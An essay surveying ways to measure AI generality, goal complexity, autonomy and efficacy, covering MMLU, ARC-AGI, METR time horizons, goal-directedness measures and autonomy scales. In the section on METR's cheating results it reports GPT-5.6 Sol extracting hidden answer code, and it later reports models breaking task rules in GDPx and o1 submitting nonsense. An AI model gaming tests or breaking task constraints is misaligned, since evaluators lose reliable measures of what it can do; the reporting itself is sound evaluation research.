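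If breadth means the number of domains in which a model reaches a pass mark, an average score doesn't really measure it. If model A scores 70% in each of ten domains, and model B scores 100% in seven and 0% in three, both average 70%. With a pass mark of 60%, A is competent in ten domains and B in seven. If the pass mark rises to 80%, A is competent in none and B still in seven. To measure breadth, a benchmark needs a score for each domain and a pass mark, but MMLU's headline figure has neither.

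AGIEval comes closest to what Morris and colleagues ask for, because it reports scores for both the average candidate and the top 1%. GPT-4 scored above the top candidates in SAT mathematics and below the average candidate in Gaokao physics. But most people who take these exams are school-leavers, not skilled adults, so their scores don't correspond to Morris and colleagues' levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that Morris and colleagues did not specify exactly how percentiles translate into levels, and that no formal procedure exists for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

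Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and the system work together and doesn't affect the system's level of performance or generality. They would therefore accept that a test of general ability doesn't measure autonomy. They also don't require a system to be in actual use. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this is because legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use.

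Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues recognise only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. The criticism is fair but easy to address, because a definition based on a range of tasks allows as many degrees of generality as there are tasks.

### How each benchmark does on the four dimensions

| Benchmark | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
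| MMLU | 57 subjects in one format | Not tested | Not tested | Choose one option |
| AGIEval | 20 exam tasks in two languages | Not tested | Not tested | One answer, sometimes after several steps |
| BIG-bench | Over 200 tasks, nearly all in text | Hardly tested, apart from a few tasks with several exchanges | Hardly tested | Mostly one answer, with a few longer games |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Many rules in one kind of puzzle | Hardly tested, though the system must find the rule itself | Not tested | One grid, sometimes after several steps |
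| ARC-AGI-3 | 135 games in one kind of grid world | Partly tested through many moves without guidance | Only inside a game that has no outside effects | Hidden goals that need planning |

The objection that benchmarks track only the breadth of tasks fits MMLU, AGIEval and BIG-bench best. Some of their questions are very hard but still have a simple goal. A medical question may require years of study, but the model only has to choose a letter. It never has to decide what to work on next, balance two aims or recover from a mistake it made an hour earlier.

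Another reason these tests don't measure efficacy is that nobody acts on the answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a chatbot's answers as a way of affecting the world because people may act on them. An answer that could have consequences in a hospital has none in a test, so no set of questions can measure efficacy.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't test breadth either, so they need a different criticism. They test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. Cognizant's small model did better than the average crowd-worker on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks but can do nothing else, which would put it at G.1 or G.2. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system with that ability would eventually have great breadth, but puzzles in a single format provide little evidence that a system can also learn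 law or cookery.

The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3. Players have to work out a game's aim and plan towards it, which ARC Prize calls a "cornerstone of autonomy". In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an ARC Prize interviewee contrasted the new games with existing benchmarks, which he called "more or less stateless" because each consists of a question and an answer. This was an exaggeration, since Masterman and colleagues had already described AgentBench, which tests models on web browsing, computer commands and video games.

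Finding a hidden goal is only part of autonomy. Every system in ARC-AGI-3 is free to make any move the game allows, so the score measures what it achieves with that freedom, not how much supervision it would need elsewhere. Autonomy also depends on the rules people set. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before every action. Removing that requirement would greatly increase its autonomy without changing the model.

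### Would a longer list of abilities fix the problem?

One response to the objection is to test a wider range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU, but this definition covers much more than academic questions.

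The team took its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to people's scores on many kinds of test. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Ten broad abilities count for up to 10 points each, for a maximum score of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
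| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and people grade a system by hand with the best tests available. In one memory task, the system must describe the main conflict in a film the user showed it last weekend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories because neither could reliably learn from earlier experience. Leaked questions matter less because graders can use new ones, but the team accepts that two graders may reach different totals.

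The totals depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero on both because the version the team graded couldn't process images or sound. The team weighted all abilities equally to favour breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

The team also warns that adding up points can hide a serious gap. A system with a total of 90 could still be unable to store memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. Combining the ten ability scores, as percentages, with the harmonic mean used in BIG-bench Extra Hard would reduce GPT-5's score from 57 to about 9 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 2. GPT-5's drop comes almost entirely from its zero for storing memories. Neither method is obviously right, so it makes sense to report all ten scores, as the team advises.

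The human comparison is also weak. The team says that 100 points represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, so many college graduates would presumably score lower. Without scores from actual people, nobody can tell whether GPT-5's 57 was far below a typical educated adult's score or fairly close to it. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so the figure doesn't show how current systems would do.

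The longer list only partly fills this gap. Planning counts towards the reasoning score, and storing memories is important for long projects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that limited memory severely restricts language models' pursuit of long-term goals. But none of the 100 points measures how independently a system acts or how much it can change its surroundings.

Hendrycks and colleagues left these out deliberately. They distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and from "Replacement AI", which does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. They say that strategically important kinds of AI such as these may arrive before or after AGI. Under their definition, a system could score 100 even if it never acted without instructions.

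### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Shane Legg, proposed a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They criticise earlier efforts, including Chollet's and *A Definition of AGI*, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Problem-solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the total to ten. Generation includes movements and computer actions as well as text, so the list comes somewhat closer to covering agency than an exam does.

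Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in several formats, using secret questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they calculate what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. This sample would provide a much better human baseline than MMLU's estimate of expert accuracy or ARC-AGI-3's comparison with successful players.

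To meet the framework's middle standard, a system must score above the human median on all ten faculties, which few people in the sample would do. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would meet the standard. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, close to what researchers find between people's scores on different intelligence tests, about 9% would, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

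The profiles in the paper are hypothetical and don't describe real systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a blog post about the framework, announced a Kaggle hackathon to build the missing tests.

The two lists imply different answers to whether tools should count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness, such as by searching the web because its own recall is unreliable. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use them together anyway. They admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

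The disagreement also affects the interpretation of GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, because summarising old moves to save space could count as a workaround for missing memory or as part of the system's memory. Testing the whole system is more useful for predicting what a product can do, while testing abilities separately is more useful for finding out why it fails.

Burnell and colleagues also leave several important properties out of their ten faculties. One is a system's *propensities*, which are what it tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how willingly it takes risks. They say that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the work it will do. Their framework would measure cognitive breadth better than the existing benchmarks do, but it isn't meant to measure autonomy or efficacy.

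### Does a test of generality have to test agency?

Defenders of broad benchmarks can reply that "general" simply means broad, so a test of generality need not measure autonomy. Breadth and autonomy also vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, rate Waymo's self-driving car as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general. A score that combined breadth and autonomy could hide these differences by giving the two systems similar results.

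It would also be odd to make autonomy part of general intelligence, because a model would then become more intelligent when its owner stopped checking its actions. Developers who wanted a higher score would have a reason to remove human oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its aims reliably match people's, and its capabilities are significantly limited.

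Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* for evaluating generality instead of intelligence. They say that intelligence has no stable definition and doesn't predict performance on practical tasks such as summarising and coding. On this view, tests should measure breadth, and ARC-AGI is more open to criticism than BIG-bench.

Some definitions of AGI do include agency, though. Burnell and colleagues quote a 2007 book that describes AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". The measure in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* includes autonomy, defined as the ability to generate goals, tasks and actions without explicit instruction. However, some of its proposed indicators test truthfulness and whether a model can detect its own uncertainty, and a model can do well on those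 by answering questions, without generating any goals of its own.

The defence is convincing for efficacy and for the part of autonomy that depends on permission, since both are largely facts about how people deploy a system. But it doesn't excuse a test that contains only short questions, because many cognitive tasks are long. Someone running a two-month study or planning an office move within a budget has to divide the work into parts, keep track of them and change the plan when something goes wrong, mostly without step-by-step instructions.

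Such tasks belong on any full list of what people can do with their minds, so a benchmark without them falls short on breadth as well as on goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own dimensions overlap here, since they write that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains. MMLU, AGIEval and BIG-bench therefore track even breadth only in part, because they cover many subjects but very few kinds of work.

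## How could the length and complexity of the goals a system can pursue be measured?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who count goal complexity among their four dimensions of agency, compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps to the exit, many paths at each junction and several things to do in parallel. They also name properties that a simple maze lacks:

- **Subgoals.** The agent has to reach intermediate goals, sometimes in a fixed order.
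- **Competing aims.** A search drone should cover as much ground as possible but also save energy.
- **Constraints.** The agent has to achieve one thing without letting another happen.
- **Underspecification.** The person who sets the goal leaves open what exactly would count as success.

They combine these properties into six levels.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursue no goal |
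| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue each fairly directly |
| GC.4 | Balance and order many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified ones |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at GC.2, because its only aim is to win, and ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. AlphaGo's lower level is odd if branching matters, since they note that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms. The levels seem to depend mostly on subgoals. Underspecified goals appear only at GC.5, although people often give chatbots vague requests. Like the levels of generality, the levels of goal complexity have no pass mark.

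Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a more concrete measure, plan length, which is judged by how long people need to do the same task. They cite work by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure. They used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The method has three steps:

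1. **Time skilled people.** Professionals attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Times of 30 and 120 minutes, for example, give 60 minutes.
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR finds the curve that best predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time.

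The curve has the same form as item-response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve gives these results:

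| Human time | Doublings from 60 minutes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 12 minutes | −2.3 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | +3 | 14% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes, so the same model would have a horizon of an hour at a 50% success rate and about 12 minutes at 80%.

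The horizon doesn't show how long the model itself works. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes may finish such a task in five minutes or take all day.

### The trend and the shortage of long tasks

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

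Growth has since been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in 2026, the point at which METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks measurements as unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection were designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, success on one more can change the estimate considerably.

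Adding longer tasks takes many more hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues collected 2,529 hours of human attempts. Fifty new tasks of one working month each (about 160 hours), with four people attempting each, would need 32,000 hours, almost 13 times as much. Times for long tasks are also less reliable, because often fewer than half of the attempts succeed and METR counts only the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the 228 tasks.

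Errors in the human times also bias the results. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same correction might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

Comparisons with people are even less certain. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human testers and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to easier tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon has therefore not clearly overtaken skilled professionals.

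METR has responded to the shortage with harder tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of a popular competition in AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a larger update whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that it includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress on tasks that a program can mark may therefore overstate progress on tasks that require judgement.

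### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

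| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the attempts removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believes the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

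METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for measuring goal complexity, because a task's rules are among the constraints that make a goal complex. A model that gets the right output by breaking them has achieved a simpler goal. But counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of these tasks legitimately if it had found no way to cheat. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the result may partly depend on that wording.

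### Is a longer task a more complex goal?

The time a person takes to complete a task measures its length but not its complexity. Labelling 500 photographs by hand takes hours but needs almost no planning, while choosing a move in a difficult chess position may take ten minutes and involve hundreds of possible continuations.

A model's horizon can also grow without any improvement in planning. Suppose a task consists of separate one-minute steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time, because $0.99^{69}$ is about 0.5, so its horizon is 69 minutes. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles its horizon to 138 minutes, although it can't do any step that it couldn't do before.

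Toby Ord explores this kind of decay in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A constant error rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times, so accumulating errors probably don't explain all of it. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. After reading the models' records, Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to better reasoning and tool use, as well as to greater reliability and recovery from mistakes.

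The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave real jobs from one of its own software projects to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models failed at this job in all 30 attempts. Across these jobs, the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR's horizons probably describe the work of a capable newcomer, not an experienced employee.

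Even on METR's own tasks, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models and compared this with the human times. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason for the plateau is that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or learning how to submit an answer, as Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again among tasks longer than the current ones.

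Horizons vary more outside software. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A statement that a model "can do 16-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

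### Measuring the other properties

To capture some of what length leaves out, Kwa and colleagues gave their longer tasks one point for each of 16 features that make real work "messy", such as unclear feedback, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks than length predicted, with success rates about eight percentage points lower for each extra point. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner half.

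This is good evidence that messiness matters separately from length, but the tasks cover only a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The similar rates of progress may not extend to work that messy.

A benchmark can also score the parts of a goal. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of computer use, divides each goal into subgoals that a system either completes or doesn't. A language model then judges at every step which subgoals the system is working on and whether it is making progress. Unlike a single pass or fail, this can show whether a system failed at the first subgoal or the last. But the evaluators define the subgoals, so the score doesn't show that the system could plan the work itself. The judging model can also make mistakes.

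*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from models' results and converts this into a predicted human time, so that researchers don't have to time people on every new benchmark. This would make long tasks much cheaper to label, but it relies on a stable relationship between difficulty and time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found and the large differences between domains are reasons to doubt that one conversion will work everywhere.

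### Tests of whole jobs

A benchmark can take tasks from actual work without measuring their complexity. OpenAI's GDPval uses assignments from many occupations, such as producing a report or a spreadsheet. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects that people have already completed, and evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

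GDPval measures how often experts prefer a model's work, but even the preferred version may contain an error that makes it unusable. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what a paying client needs to know. Both tests give the model a brief that specifies the product, so neither measures whether it can turn a vague need into such a brief, which is often a difficult part of a job.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this benchmark than the model's predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran the test itself, and without a human comparison the gain shows progress between the two models but not how close either is to doing the job.

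Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx* for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers 11 fields they expect to be especially valuable for AI companies, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that each task has an eight-hour limit and that SemiAnalysis wants to replace GDPval's one-off documents with realistic working environments. In the finance tasks, for example, the system has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

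Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. The scores are low partly because safety filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would come first. Every model scored zero in law, which could mean that the models can't do the work, or that the pass mark is so strict that one small fault fails an otherwise good result.

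GDPx also measures whether models obey constraints, which is rarely measured. In its alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a system can be good at reaching a result without being able to stay within limits.

Companies' records of their own use of AI are closer still to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks inside these companies than METR's trend would suggest. He writes that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend predicted. He attributes the difference to benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them. That fits the results on messy tasks, but a few months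 of data from one company are too little to establish the long-term rate. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Ability and goal-directedness

A system can fail at a long task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system uses its abilities towards a given goal. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that it had abandoned the task early in half of them, either submitting nonsense or not checking its solution.

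In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks that involve building towers from blocks. To do well, a model has to estimate the blocks' heights from several measurements, choose a good combination and stack it. The team first tested each model on these subtasks separately. They used the results to calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully, then compared this with how well it actually did.

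Suppose that acting at random produces a 20 cm tower, and a model's results on the subtasks imply it could build one of 50 cm. If the model builds a 35 cm tower, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over random behaviour, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weaker model that could reach only 30 cm would score 1 if it reached that height.

Goal-directedness was only weakly related to performance on the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could stack blocks almost perfectly when that was all they had to do. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally also took more measurements and rebuilt fallen towers more often, although some of Google's Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. This agreement supports the method, since a system that puts more effort into a goal would be expected to do both. These models are now old, so the scores don't show how current ones behave.

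The method assumes that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than the whole task. If a model doesn't use its full ability even on a subtask, the team will underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. The team could also underestimate goal-directedness, because combining subtasks may be a separate ability. If a model lost track of its measurements while stacking, for example, the method would count a memory failure as low goal-directedness. Several models used their abilities fully on one task but not on others, so a single result doesn't describe a model in general. The team tested only goals stated in the prompt, not any that a model may have acquired in training.

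### Inferring goals from behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues take a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps to predict its actions. For each level of success at the goal, they consider the most random way of acting that achieves it, called the *maximum-entropy policy*. They then find the level at which this policy best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. In simplified form:

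$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\log_2 \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the system takes in situation $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum-entropy policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours actions that serve the goal. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

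A robot might face two doors, one of which leads to its charger. If it picks each door half the time, the goal of charging doesn't help predict its choice, and the measure is 0. If it picks the charger 90% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same and the measure is 0.53 bits. If it always picks the charger, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

When a system's goal is unknown, an evaluator can use the method to search for the goal that best predicts its behaviour. This could reveal goals that the developer didn't intend, which Everitt and colleagues' method can't do. But if the evaluator allows every possible goal, any consistent behaviour will fit one perfectly. For example, a machine that always turns left would count as fully directed towards turning left. The result therefore depends on which goals the evaluator considers plausible.

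The totals are also hard to compare between tasks. Ten independent choices like the robot's would give 5.3 bits instead of 0.53, even though the robot would be no more consistent. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms work for *Markov decision processes*, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. A two-month study is harder to describe this way than a small maze.

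The measure also doesn't separate ability from effort. If the robot's route-planning software makes mistakes, the robot will pick the wrong door more often and score lower, even if it is using all its ability.

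## How could a system's independence and its effect on the world be measured?

METR's time horizons come from tests in which a model works alone on a computer that the testers set up. These tests don't show how closely people supervise the same model in actual use, or how much it can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework covers supervision under autonomy and the power to change things under efficacy.

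### Levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The Society of Automotive Engineers has a six-level scale for cars, from no automation to a car that drives itself in all conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car scale to AI agents in general.

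| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A.0: None | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1: Restricted | Does one task automatically and the rest under direct oversight |
| A.2: Partial | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over |
| A.3: Intermediate | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | Does every task alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
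| A.5: Full | Does every task without oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools A.3, and Waymo's self-driving car A.4. The scale suits cars better than general systems, because driving consists of a known set of tasks, unlike the office work a general system might do. Even AlphaGo's rating depends on what counts as a task. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that people start and end its games and deal with technical faults.

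Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang base their scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on the user's role. They illustrate the scale with one agent and one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
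| L2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked, for example by a login page, or needs approval for an important step |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop |

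The user's role is easier to check than a share of "all tasks", since anyone can see whether a product has a button for taking over. The top levels also differ, because an L5 agent still has an off-switch while an A.5 system is free of all control. A weakness of the role-based scale is that the user may not be the only person in charge. A passenger in a Waymo car does none of the driving and is close to an observer, but other people can monitor the car remotely and help in unusual situations. According to *Defining AI Agents*, no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet.

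### Possible and granted autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, whereas Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. A capable agent can have little autonomy under the second definition, while a simple one that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

It helps to measure *possible autonomy*, which is how little help a system needs to do a job to a given standard, separately from *granted autonomy*, which is what people allow it to do without asking. Its autonomy in practice can differ from both, since a user may permit everything and still interrupt every few minutes.

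### Inspecting an agent's code

People can partly judge how much autonomy an agent has been given by looking at its software. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, examined ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One AutoGen setting controls when an agent consults a person. "Always" makes it ask after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until someone tells it to stop, and "never" lets it run without waiting for anyone. Three researchers looked for this setting and four other features, and agreed on a rating for each application.

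| Feature | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Access to the internet and the host computer | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Limits on exchanges between agents | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Consultation with a person | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Ways for people to monitor it | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Code inspection is cheap, and it is safe because nobody has to run the agent. It also shows the influence of default settings, which most of the developers kept. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that runs an agent's code in a protected container.

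The ratings are not yet very reliable. Before the researchers settled on joint ratings, their agreement was 0.65 for consultation with a person but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add tools of their own. Some of the final ratings also look inconsistent. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, as having one sub-agent that consults a person and others that don't. Their scoring rule puts mixed cases in the middle, but they rate Dream Team higher on this feature and GraphRag_Ollama lower.

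Even a perfect reading of an agent's code would leave some questions about its autonomy unanswered. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. The code also can't show whether the person approving a request reads it first.

### Counting interventions

Another approach is to count how often people step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, they intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

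The success rate matters because the count could also fall if people stopped paying attention. But the count covers all sessions and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so the figures don't show that hard tasks in particular needed less help. The users also worked for the company that makes the agent.

A count of human interventions doesn't reflect how long the agent worked or how much each intervention changed. Three interventions count the same in ten minutes as in an eight-hour day, though the rate is 48 times higher over the ten minutes. A click on "approve" also counts the same as a complete rewrite of the agent's plan.

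Feng and colleagues propose *assisted evaluation*, a test that takes into account the kind of help an agent receives. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person (or another AI system) joins in, first only to approve or reject, then to give advice, and so on down the levels. The agent's level is the one at which it passes with the least involvement from the helper.

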